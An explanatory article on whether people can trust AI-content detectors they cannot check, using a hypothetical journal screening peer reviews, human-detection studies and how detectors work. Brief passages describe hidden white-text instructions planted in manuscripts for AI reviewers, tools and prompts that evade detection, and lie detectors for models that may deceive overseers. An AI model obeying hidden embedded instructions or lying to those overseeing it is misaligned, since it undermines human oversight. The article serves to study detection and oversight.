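# Relying on AI Detectors Whose Verdicts People Cannot Check

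## What it means to rely on a verdict nobody can check

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether text, images, video or audio came from an AI system or a person. Publishers, universities and newsrooms have used them mostly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some more experimental detectors examine AI systems themselves, for instance to estimate whether a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) believes what it is saying. People use both kinds when they cannot judge for themselves, so whoever receives a verdict usually cannot confirm it by looking at the item. How far to trust the verdict then depends on what that person knows about the detector.

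### A journal with 240 flags

Suppose a scientific journal forbids its peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess manuscripts, from having AI write their reviews. The journal runs a detector over 2,000 reviews and it flags 240, but no editor can tell by reading which of those flags are right.

The journal in the example is imaginary, but its numbers are typical. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) ran their own detector on 406 reviews from 2025 at the journal *Nature Communications*. It flagged 50 of them, about 12%, as in the example. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, it flagged 392 of 1,961. Some screenings are much bigger. According to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), the American Association for Cancer Research ran a commercial detector on 29,544 review comments from ten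 of its journals.

Poor quality no longer seems to be a reliable sign that AI wrote a review. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI-generated reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid experts whose work editors and authors had judged unusually good. An editor who attributes only thin reviews to AI may therefore blame a hurried person and miss a careful review written by a model. Some editors still trust themselves to recognize AI text. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, describes three largely AI-generated manuscripts that arrived for review within two months, and answers the question of how anyone could know with "I can tell." Munger may well be right about those three, but such a reader won't notice AI text that reads naturally.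 Only a test on texts of known origin could show how often these judgments are wrong.

A detector is software that takes an item and returns a verdict or score about a hidden fact. In the journal's case, the item is a review and the hidden fact is whether AI wrote it. The ground truth is the actual answer for an item, known independently of the detector. Each of the 2,000 reviews has a ground truth, which the reviewer normally knows but the editors do not. If the editors ask, a reviewer with something to lose may not answer truthfully.

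Ground truth also requires a definite question, and "did AI write this?" is ambiguous when a person and a model share the work. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, built a collection of reviews with different amounts of human work. Some were written entirely by a person, and others by a language model given the paper and the reviewing guidelines. In between, a model expanded a person's key points into a full review, or only polished the grammar and flow of a review that a person had finished. Several conferences allow polishing but forbid the other uses of a model. Suppose the journal does the same, so that a polished review counts as human-written. Flagging that review as AI-written would be a false accusation. Under a stricter rule that forbids polishing, the same flag would be correct, even though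 neither the text nor the software had changed.

With that settled, every review falls into one of four cells:

| | AI wrote the review | A person wrote the review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positives: unknown | False positives: unknown | 240 |
| Detector does not flag it | False negatives: unknown | True negatives: unknown | 1,760 |
| Total | Unknown | Unknown | 2,000 |

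The journal's editors know only what is in the right-hand column. They would see the same totals whether all 240 flags were right or all were wrong.

The two error rates are calculated down the columns. The false positive rate is the share of human-written reviews that the detector flags. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written reviews that it flags, and the AI-written reviews it misses are the false negatives. The base rate is the share of all 2,000 reviews that AI wrote. An editor most wants a different number, the share of the 240 flags that are right, which is calculated along the top row. It depends on the base rate as well as on both error rates. People often misread a false positive rate of 1% as meaning that 1% of flags are wrong.

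Most detectors compute a score first and flag an item when the score passes a threshold. The chairs of one track at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to screen submitted papers. They report that it divides a paper into windows of text, gives each window a probability of containing AI-generated text, and flags the window if the probability exceeds 0.75. The chairs added their own threshold, rejecting outright any paper with at least 90% of its windows flagged. Raising a threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. The journal's figure of 240 therefore depends partly on the threshold, and with a different one the same software could have returned 150 or 400 flags on the same reviews.

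A reference set would fill in the empty cells. This is a collection of items whose origin is known, which people use to measure a detector's errors or set its threshold. Saha and colleagues took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before language models could have written them, and had current models generate the AI-written ones. For three of the detectors they tested, they chose thresholds at which the software flagged none of the human-written reviews in a set kept for that purpose. The journal could do something similar with its own archive, but not with the 2,000 reviews themselves, because their origin is unknown and running the detector on them again would not reveal it.

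### Checking a verdict and validating an instrument

People rely all the time on readings they do not check. A parent who takes a child's temperature has no better way to check the thermometer's reading, but does not need one, because someone has tested thermometers of that make against known temperatures.

It is easy to confuse checking a verdict with validating a detector. Checking means finding out, without relying on the detector, whether the verdict on a particular item is right. Validating a detector means measuring how often it is wrong on items whose ground truth is known, and then arguing that new items resemble those. The editors can use the resulting error rate to estimate how many of the 240 flags are wrong, but not to identify which ones.

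According to Tal's *Calibration* (2017), calibration establishes a reliable relation between an instrument's "indications" and features of the objects it measures. *Metrological Traceability*, by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, a document of the US standards institute NIST, divides the operation into two steps. Someone first applies the instrument to standards whose values are known and records how its indications relate to those values. The user then applies that relation in reverse to get a value from a new indication. The user's justification for believing that value comes entirely from the first step. The standards can also be classifications, such as the species of a plant, provided there is a reference that the relevant community accepts. A detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict like "AI wrote this" could therefore be calibrated, but only with an agreed definition and examples that fit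 it.

A home pregnancy test is a closer comparison, since it also returns a yes or a no. It responds to hCG, a hormone that rises in early pregnancy. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for Over-the-Counter (OTC) Human Chorionic Gonadotropin (hCG) 510(k)s* (2000) recommends that makers try a new test on at least 100 fresh urine specimens. The user tests half of each specimen with the new test, and a professional tests the other half with both the new test and an existing one. Alternatively, makers can give home users coded specimens, some positive and some negative. The guidance also recommends testing specimens with hCG added in known amounts just above and just below the level the test can detect, and urine with high levels of three related hormones that might cause a false positive. According to an FDA summary, testers of one recent product used ten concentrations of hCG, traceable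 to a World Health Organization standard.

Much of this also applies to AI detectors. Polished reviews are like the related hormones in that the journal's rule allows them, but they resemble the reviews it forbids. Every detector that Saha and colleagues tried classed some of them as AI-generated. A test that used only untouched human reviews would have missed these errors.

The comparison with a pregnancy test fails in two ways. First, a laboratory can add a known dose of hormone and be confident that it is the same substance a pregnant woman produces, whereas a researcher who has a model write a review can only guess whether it resembles what reviewers submit after their own prompting and editing. Second, pregnancy becomes obvious within months, so people would soon learn that a test was bad. Most of the 240 flagged reviewers will deny using a model or say nothing, and the journal will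 never learn the truth, so a detector can be wrong for years without anyone having reason to notice.

### When the comparison is missing, old or the seller's own

A detector's output looks the same whether or not anyone has tested it on known cases of the kind it now judges. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, a company that advertised its text detector as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, the underlying model was trained only for academic writing, but the company sold it for checking online content in general. Independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, close to chance. A customer who pasted in a blog post could not have learned this from the verdict. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

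More often, the comparison exists but covers only one of the two kinds of error. Shen and Wang trained their detector on reviews from 2021, and it flagged 1 of 635 *Nature Communications* reviews from 2022 and 2023. Few reviewers can have been using chatbots then, so this is decent evidence of a low false positive rate, at least for reviews from that period. The evidence that the detector catches AI-written reviews is much weaker. All the synthetic reviews in the training data came from one model, DeepSeek Reasoner, with one fixed prompt, and Shen and Wang acknowledge that they do not know how well the detector handles text from ChatGPT or Gemini. It produced 50 flags, but it could also have missed many AI-written reviews.

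Comparisons also go out of date. Possolo and colleagues explain that NIST's calibration results apply to one instrument at the time of the test, and that users have to re-examine the chain of comparisons periodically. A thermometer becomes less accurate because the thermometer changes, but a text detector can become less accurate without changing, because the writing around it changes. New models appear, people run AI text through "humanizer" tools that rewrite it to escape detection, and reviewers who have read chatbot prose for years may start to sound like it. That last change would also make old archives a poorer comparison, because reviews from 2017 show how people wrote in 2017. Chicago Booth reports that researchers who audited detectors recommend regular repeat audits for reasons like these. The software changes as well. The NeurIPS chairs used version 3.3.2 of Pangram, and by October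 2026 the company was publishing results for Pangram 4, so an error rate for one version is only a rough guide to the other's.

Pangram tested one of its own models on peer reviews from ICLR 2022 and reports that it never confused fully human reviews with fully AI-generated ones. The design is sensible because those reviews predate ChatGPT. But outsiders have to take much on trust, including whether any of the reviews were in the training data. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) describes this as a general problem with detectors, because their accuracy claims rest on proprietary data and methods.

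Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects that two case studies published by the company each cover only one kind of error. In one, the detector missed only 2 of 1,000 AI-written texts, and in the other it flagged none of 25,996 student essays. A program that flagged everything would beat the first result, and one that flagged nothing would match the second. Bender also finds the perfect score suspicious, because perfect scores usually indicate a fault in the evaluation, such as test items that leaked into the training data. That suspicion is reasonable as a default but probably too strong here. The NeurIPS chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference as a control, and no paper had even half of its windows flagged. Saha and colleagues also found no false positives among fully human reviews, although they warn that Pangram may have trained on those reviews.

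A validation study can still be sound when the seller runs it, as makers of pregnancy tests do. But the FDA recommends the design of those studies in advance and reviews the data before the product is sold, whereas the FTC acted against Workado after customers had already bought its detector. The journal's editors therefore have to check the detector themselves, and they can do some of this work without seeing the code. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer deBoer spliced human and AI-generated passages together and submitted the results to Pangram dozens of times. Every report classified the text as entirely human or entirely AI. The test was informal, but deBoer knew what each text contained, which is essential for validation.

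### Why people cannot check

People may be unable to check a verdict for different reasons, and the reason affects what they can do about it. With the 240 reviews, they lack the perceptual skill. The features that distinguish AI prose are on the page, but they are statistical regularities too faint or too spread out for a reader to pick up reliably. This is the most favourable case for validation, because people can still test a detector on texts whose origin they know, such as those they wrote, generated or found in an old archive.

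Sometimes people cannot check a verdict because the test requires a secret key. Some AI companies, for example, build a watermark into their output, a signal that people do not perceive but a matching detector finds. Saha and colleagues recount a similar method in peer review. In 2026, the conference ICML hid instructions in white text inside the manuscripts it sent out, for any AI model that read them to work a covert mark into the review. An organiser who knows the mark can look for it, but an editor who does not know it sees an ordinary review, as does an accused reviewer who wants to contest the finding. They have to rely on someone who knows the mark being willing to check the verdict for them and report the result honestly.

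Verdicts are hardest to check when they concern what a language model believes. A sincere answer and a deceptive one may match word for word, so the text doesn't show whether the model believes it. Researchers therefore build lie detectors, which predict whether a model is stating something it believes to be false, in some cases from the model's internal activity. A flagged reviewer at least knows the truth about the review, but there may be no person who knows whether a model is lying, and what the model says about itself is in doubt.

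This matters for what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot judge the output directly. Suppose a model reports that a million lines of code contain no security holes, and no engineer has the time or ability to confirm it. The engineers might instead run a lie detector on the report to see whether the model is being honest. They could not check the detector's verdict either, so their confidence in it would rest, like the editors' confidence, on how the detector had done on known cases. The editors can find archived reviews that people certainly wrote, but nobody has a comparable archive of lies that AI systems told unprompted, with a record of what the system actually believed each time. The lies that researchers instruct or train a model to tell may not resemble unprompted ones.

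## Testing whether people can check the verdicts

The journal's editors could ask a colleague which of their 240 flags look wrong. That helps only if the colleague can tell AI writing from human writing noticeably better than by guessing. Researchers have tested this ability many times, with text, images, voices and video, and most people have little of it, though there are exceptions, including impressive ones for text.

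### What most people can do

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated content made to pass as real. An earlier version of the analysis, *As good as chance*, reports average accuracy of 55.5%, against 50% for guessing. The averages were 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, and the margin of error around each includes 50%. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found almost the same average for faces alone, 56.1% across 36 studies, but concluded that people perform above chance. The disagreement is about statistical precision, and either way an editor who is right 56% of the time is not much help. In experiments that tried to improve performance, for example by training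 people with feedback, the averages rose to 65% in the first analysis and 62% in the second.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Only eight of 34 accuracy estimates were statistically above 50%: all three for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. This count probably understates people's ability, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of raters, not on how many items each one judged. For example, two people who screened personal statements for a physical therapy programme spotted the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but a study with only two raters could not pass this test however accurate they were.

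Knowing the subject does not seem to help people much in judging text. In studies that Ramos covers, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time, and 17 readers of medical school applications did so for personal statements 56% of the time. These people are probably the closest match to the journal's editors.

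For images, the largest test is a Microsoft quiz that Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) describe in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 players made roughly 287,000 judgements, and 62% were right. About two thirds of the images they saw were AI-generated, so that score overstates their skill. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. The AI images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3, Amazon Titan and a few other generators, all more than two years old. Players did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. The three images that fooled the most people were real photographs, including one of US troops in Afghanistan that only 12.6% of players got right. Roca and colleagues report that Microsoft's own detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-generated images.

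Results like these depend heavily on the generator. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 people 25 real images and 25 AI images from five generators. Participants recognized 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, as Ramos notes. Images from newer models are not always harder to recognize. Microsoft's players recognized fewer than half of the faces from generative adversarial networks, an older technique whose output looks like amateur photography.

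*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 adults aged 18 to 30, with hypotheses registered in advance. Each participant judged 40 faces, half of them generated with Adobe Firefly, and 40 voices, half of them cloned with ElevenLabs. They were right about 65.5% of the faces and 54% of the voices. Participants' skill with faces barely predicted their skill with voices, so an organisation cannot test reviewers on one and assign them to the other. Their confidence modestly predicted their accuracy for faces but did not predict it for voices.

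In *Warning*, a 2023 study of synthetic speech, listeners misjudged only a quarter of the clips, so newer cloning tools may have removed many of the cues people used to hear. The speaker's spouse or close friend might still do better than a stranger. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, the 2025 study that supplied the clones for Ivory and colleagues, also used only speakers the listeners did not know.

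People sometimes judge videos more accurately than software does. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors trained on standard research datasets. On clips taken from YouTube, people averaged 74% and the detectors 61%. On videos that volunteers had filmed at home and face-swapped copies of them, people averaged 78% and the detectors 54%. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that students were right 63% of the time on older face-swap videos, compared with 49% for the better of two detectors. On still faces from StyleGAN2, a generator several years old, the students did no better than guessing, while the best detector scored 97%. Finding out whether people or software do better on a particular kind of item therefore requires testing both on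 it.

### Skilled readers and a suspicious crowd

The best evidence that some people can recognize AI writing comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to judge nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. The first batch had 30 human-written articles and 30 by GPT-4o. Four people who did not use chatbots for writing labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, and rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. A fifth person, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well.

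These five frequent users then judged another 240 articles, half of them generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, or o1-Pro. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the signs the five had said they looked for. By majority vote, the five misjudged only one of the 300 articles and never labeled a human-written article as AI-generated. Of the detectors the researchers ran on the same articles, only Pangram did about as well.

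This makes Munger's "I can tell" look more plausible, but the group was much more reliable than some of its members. One of the five caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles in the first batch, 17% of the o1-Pro articles and none of the AI articles in the last batch, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. The human articles were professionally edited pieces from publications such as the *New York Times*, unlike peer reviews by busy scientists, many of whom write in a second language. The models tested are also about two years old.

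Crowds can also do better than individuals. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether images and videos are AI-generated. Some posters already know the answer and post the image or video as a challenge. A bot later publishes their answer next to the community's overall verdict. On 285 such posts, the community was right 72.3% of the time. Members can read each other's comments and search for an image's source, so they are not entirely unaided. The answers come from the posters, most of whom never supplied one.

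The community misjudged real posts more often than AI posts. It called 55 of 166 real posts AI (33%) and missed 24 of 119 AI posts (20%). Over the year, the odds that it would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month. It also seems to have caught more of the AI posts over time, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. The simplest explanation is that members became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, although Elmas notes that the generators and the mix of posts may also have changed.

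### Separating skill from suspicion

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish a perceptive reviewer from a suspicious one. A reviewer who labels 90% of items as AI at random will score 82% on average on a test where 90% of the items are AI.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two qualities. Let H be a reviewer's true positive rate and F the same reviewer's false positive rate. Then

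d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is zero for anyone who cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The criterion c measures bias, and is negative for someone who leans towards "AI". The suspicious reviewer has H and F both at 90%, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.3.

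The table applies this to the studies above. Ivory and colleagues report d′ themselves, and the other values follow from the two rates.

| Who judged what | AI items called AI | Real items called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, StyleGAN2 faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 31% | 33% | −0.1 |
| People who don't write with chatbots, GPT-4o articles (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
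| Young adults, cloned voices (Ivory and colleagues) | 51% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Quiz players, images (Roca and colleagues) | 63% | about 41% | 0.6 |
| Students, face-swap videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Young adults, Firefly faces (Ivory and colleagues) | 57% | 26% | 0.9 |
| r/RealOrAI, mixed media (Elmas) | 80% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Frequent chatbot users, individually, GPT-4o articles (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

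The Reddit community has some skill, but it would be a poor judge of the 240 reviewers because it calls a third of real items AI. Software can have the same problem. The video detector that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tested caught 83% of the fakes but also flagged 86% of the real videos, so its high catch rate didn't show that it could tell them apart.

### A blind test for reviewers

The journal can test its own reviewers in much the same way. Half the test set should be texts from its archive that predate chatbots, and half should be texts written by current models, some prompted to sound human. The testers should remove dates and other giveaways, and hide the detector's verdicts because they would sway the reviewers.

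Thirty human-written and 30 AI-generated reviews, as in each of Russell and colleagues' batches, are a reasonable minimum. Someone who guesses will get 38 or more of the 60 right about one time in 40, so a journal that tests 40 editors who are all guessing should expect about one to look skilled. Testing that editor on a second batch will usually show that they were guessing. Thirty human-written reviews are a small sample for measuring false alarms, because an editor who wrongly accuses one author in ten has a 4% chance of judging all 30 correctly.

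Whether to announce the test depends on the job being tested. In one small study that Ramos reviewed, participants identified their conversation partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew it might be a chatbot, and 52% when nobody had told them. Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content* summarizes a 2024 experiment at the University of Reading in which researchers slipped 63 exam submissions by GPT-4 into ordinary marking, and markers flagged four as suspicious. If the journal relies on its editors to notice AI reviews that the detector missed, it should slip reviews it knows are AI-written into their normal work. An announced test is fair for colleagues who check flagged reviews, because the flag has already made them suspicious.

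The detector should judge the same reviews, because a colleague who is less accurate than the detector may still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Suppose 40 of the journal's 240 flags are wrong. Colleagues who guess will uphold about 120 flags, 20 of them wrong, which is still one in six. Someone as good as the frequent chatbot users in the table would uphold about 185 of the 200 correct flags and only one or two of the wrong ones, if their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. But the mistakes may well be related. When the frequent users wrongly suspected a human author, they often cited words like "delve" and "crucial", and a detector could easily react to the same words. If 30 of the 40 innocent reviewers write that way, a colleague might uphold all 30 flags, and that agreement with the detector would look like independent confirmation.

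Postiglione and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by pooling several people's ratings of each video, doing the same for the detectors, and counting the videos on which both pools were confidently wrong. They found none. The phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, was close to zero, and they concluded that the errors were independent. This is only weak evidence of independence, because on the YouTube clips the people made 19 confident errors and the detectors made one, so the two would hardly ever have coincided by chance. The accuracy of the combined pools is more informative. On the YouTube clips, people and detectors together were right 94% of the time, against 89% for the people and 87% for the detectors. On the home videos, adding the detectors did not improve on the people's 93%.

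A more direct test uses the detector's own mistakes. The journal could run the detector over several thousand archived reviews, collect the ones it wrongly flags, mix them with AI-written reviews it rightly flags, and ask colleagues to sort them. Their d′ on this set measures how well they can tell false flags from correct ones, which is the job they would have in practice. If the archived reviews yield only two or three false flags, there may be little for a human reader to correct.

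If d′ on this set is close to zero, the journal should drop the reading step, because it would overturn flags at random and lead the accused to think that a competent person had checked. On current evidence, most people would probably score close to zero when reading text or listening to strangers' voices. An editor can still ask a flagged reviewer for drafts or other evidence, which takes no skill at spotting AI prose.

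Ordinary reviewers are worth keeping where their pooled judgement corrects the detector, as with the home videos, on which the pooled detectors scored only 61%. For text, the journal should use only readers who have passed the test, and have several of them judge each flagged text separately. At the $2 per text that Russell and colleagues paid, five readers for all 240 flagged texts would cost $2,400. The readers would need a new test whenever an important new model comes out, since a reader who does well on one model's prose can fail on the next model's.

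## How detectors judge text, images and video from content alone

If the journal's editors cannot confirm a flag by reading the review, they might try to confirm it by examining how the detector reached it. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) sorts the available techniques into five groups. Four require someone to act in advance, for example by adding a watermark, attaching metadata or logging what a model produces. The fifth works from the finished text alone, so it is the only one the journal can use when nobody has taken such steps. These detectors measure how closely an item resembles known AI output, and they differ in what they compare.

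### Scoring text by how predictable it is

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and picking one, usually a likely one. The same model can score text from any source by calculating the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Text written by a model tends to score as more predictable than text written by a person.

Perplexity turns this into a single number. Suppose a model reads "The paper is well written", and after "The paper" it gives "is" a probability of 1/2, "well" 1/8 and "written" 1/4. Expressed as halvings, or bits, that is 1, 3 and 2, an average of 2. The perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely words at each step. For "The paper is oddly seaworthy", the probabilities might be 1/2, 1/256 and 1/4,096. The average is then 7 bits and the perplexity 128. For a text of L words, the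 general formula is

log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

and a low value points to a machine.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) defines burstiness as how much perplexity varies across a text. A review that alternates between sentences like these two averages 4.5 bits per word, which is a perplexity of about 23. A review whose sentences all score 4.5 bits has the same perplexity but no burstiness. Detectors that use burstiness treat the uneven review as more likely to be written by a human.

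This calculation is unusually easy to inspect because anyone with an open model can repeat it. But repeating it only confirms that the model could predict the words. Emi and Spero note that perplexity methods misclassify human documents that were in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. A review written in the stock phrases of peer review can also be misclassified, though the problem is milder.

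Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which the detector never sees. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request, those two words are an improbable pair, and the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two closely related models:

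B = log PPL ÷ log X-PPL

The top line measures how improbable the actual words were. The bottom line, the cross-perplexity, measures how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other, averaged over the text. It estimates how surprising a machine's next word would be at each point. The capybara text scored 2.20 on the top line, but its bottom line was even higher, about 3.0, so the ratio was 0.73. Binoculars flags any text with a ratio below 0.901.

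A journal editor could rerun Binoculars and get the same ratio, but Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the detector gives no explanation for any particular text. They say it predicts how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. The US Constitution has a ratio of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and two more of the 11 famous texts they tried also fall in that range. These flags are reasonable as predictions of what a model could generate, because a model can easily produce the Constitution, but the journal needs to know who actually wrote a review.

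Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, look at what happens when the text changes slightly. Their method has three steps:

1. Hide random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, and have a second model fill the gaps. Repeat this to get, say, 100 slightly different versions.
2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every version under the model that may have written the text.
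3. Subtract the average for the versions from the figure for the original, and divide by the spread among the versions.

A language model picks likely words, so almost any change to its text lowers the text's probability score, while changes to human text may raise or lower it. A detector can score a passage and 100 slightly reworded versions, then divide the difference between the original's score and the versions' average by the spread of the versions' scores. If the original scores −300 and the versions average −312 with a spread of 4, the result is 3, which suggests a machine wrote the passage. If the original scores −340 and the versions average −341 with the same spread, the result is 0.25. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) gets a similar measure without scoring 100 rewrites by comparing each word with the alternatives at that position.

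All of these methods need a scoring model that resembles the one that wrote the text. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, a paper from a company that sells a rival detector, found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught under 3% of paper reviews written by models from late 2025. They attribute this to the age of the scoring models. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaDetectGPT* that log probabilities alone may not be the best statistic, and they add a component learned from data.

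### Training a classifier on examples

Most commercial detectors now learn the whole distinction between human and AI writing from examples. GPTZero's own paper describes a deep neural network trained on labelled texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested GPTZero's May 2026 model, writes that it relies on perplexity and burstiness, but according to Emi and Spero, that was true of the original version. The difference matters to an editor because a trained network can fail in other ways than a detector that relies on those two measures.

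Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels, but nobody specifies which differences between human and AI content it should use. The easiest difference to learn may have nothing to do with authorship. Adam and colleagues describe a collection of scientific papers in which the human text is all lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal capitals and spacing. A network trained on that collection could tell the two apart very well by detecting capital letters.

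Pangram's developers, Emi and Spero, describe two defences in their 2024 report. One is the mirror prompt, which has a model write a counterpart to every human text in the training set, on the same topic and of about the same length. For example, the counterpart to a business review is a review of the same business with the same star rating. Topic and length then no longer distinguish the human texts from the model's, so the network has to rely on other differences.

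Their other defence is to train on hard human examples. Adding more random texts stopped helping at about 40,000 per type of writing, because the network already classified most of them easily. So they took a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, held back 4 million for testing, and ran a partly trained classifier over the rest. They collected human texts that it wrongly flagged as AI-written, generated a mirror of each, and added both to the training set. They then retrained the classifier and repeated the process until it stopped improving. On the held-back texts, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

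This is a sensible way to protect people who write like a model, provided the pool contains writing by people like them. The 2024 pool had 15 million reviews of businesses and products and 3 million scientific papers, but peer reviews aren't on its list of sources. Later versions of the pool may well include them.

Experiments can show what a classifier's verdicts cannot, namely whether it has learned authorship or some accident of its training data. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers from 30 countable features of a text, such as its vocabulary and sentence structure. The classifiers scored 0.97 out of 1 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, but did much worse on types of text and generators they had not been trained on. The features that mattered most also differed markedly between the two benchmarks. One drew much of its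 human text from fiction and the other from sources like Wikipedia and Reddit, so the classifiers had partly learned what was peculiar to each collection. Pangram's network is far larger and its training data far more varied, so it may have less of this problem. Outsiders can't settle this by inspecting the network, because even with access to its weights they would find only a very long list of numbers.

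### Images and video

Artefact methods look for traces of how a generator builds an image. Many generators compute a small grid of values and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. A Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies, may show that pattern as bright dots that photographs normally lack. Other methods examine the characteristic noise that a camera's sensor leaves on every photograph. A face pasted in from elsewhere interrupts that noise. In video, software can also compare lip movements with the sound, measure flicker between frames, or look for the slight colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin.

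A trained examiner can see the dots in the spectrum, so these methods come closest to giving people evidence they can inspect. But the dots are evidence that an image was enlarged in a certain way, and ordinary editing software enlarges images too. An examiner who finds no dots also learns little, because compression can erase them when someone uploads the image, and a newer generator may never produce them.

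Other detectors build on a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for general use. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It converts any image into a list of several hundred numbers that describe its content and appearance. In 2023, Ojha, Li and Lee used these numbers, without retraining CLIP, to separate real images from the output of one older generator. Their detector also worked on many images from quite different generators. They argued that a network trained from scratch learns the fingerprint of the generator it has seen and treats everything else as real, whereas nobody had tuned CLIP to any such fingerprint. A video detector can score each frame this way and combine the scores, or add a component that tracks changes over time. Anyone who runs CLIP can see the numbers, but hardly any of them correspond to a property a person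 could name, let alone look for in the picture.

Reconstruction methods test how well a generator can reproduce the image. Many generators work on a compressed version of a picture and use a decoder to turn it into pixels. AEROBLADE compresses the suspect image, decodes it and measures what changed. An image that came from the same decoder returns almost intact, while a photograph usually loses more fine detail. DIRE, an earlier method, also measures what changed, but it reconstructs the image using the generator's whole process of adding and removing noise. Some researchers instead use reconstruction to certify that an image is real.

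Here a person can compare the original image with the copy and see where they differ. The comparison is evidence about that generator, but a photograph of a clear sky may also be copied almost perfectly because it has so little detail to lose. Like the text of the US Constitution, such a photograph is a human product that a machine can easily reproduce. An image from a generator with a different decoder may change as much in copying as a photograph does.

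### What highlighted sentences and heat maps add

Many detectors mark the sentences or image regions that contributed most to a verdict. GPTZero's version, Deep Scan, scores each sentence by how much its presence affects the probability that the document is AI-generated. When Adam and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sentences from 100 documents, the AI probability dropped. This is good evidence that the highlights reflect what moves GPTZero's score, though the researchers say only that the sentences are correlated with the predictions, "even if they are not necessarily causal".

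Even if the highlights show exactly which sentences produced the flag, an editor still has to decide whether such sentences indicate AI, and most editors cannot make that judgement. Some highlights hardly help. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) lists "system", "background", "White" and "Lemay" among the words its detector treats as key indicators of AI text. "Lemay" looks like a surname from the test data. An editor can confirm that it is on the page but cannot tell why it should count against the author.

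Other cues make more sense. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. These ratios compare large collections of text, and individual writers can differ from them. A reviewer accused of using AI may have favored "notably" for 20 years, and a detector would highlight the word in the same way.

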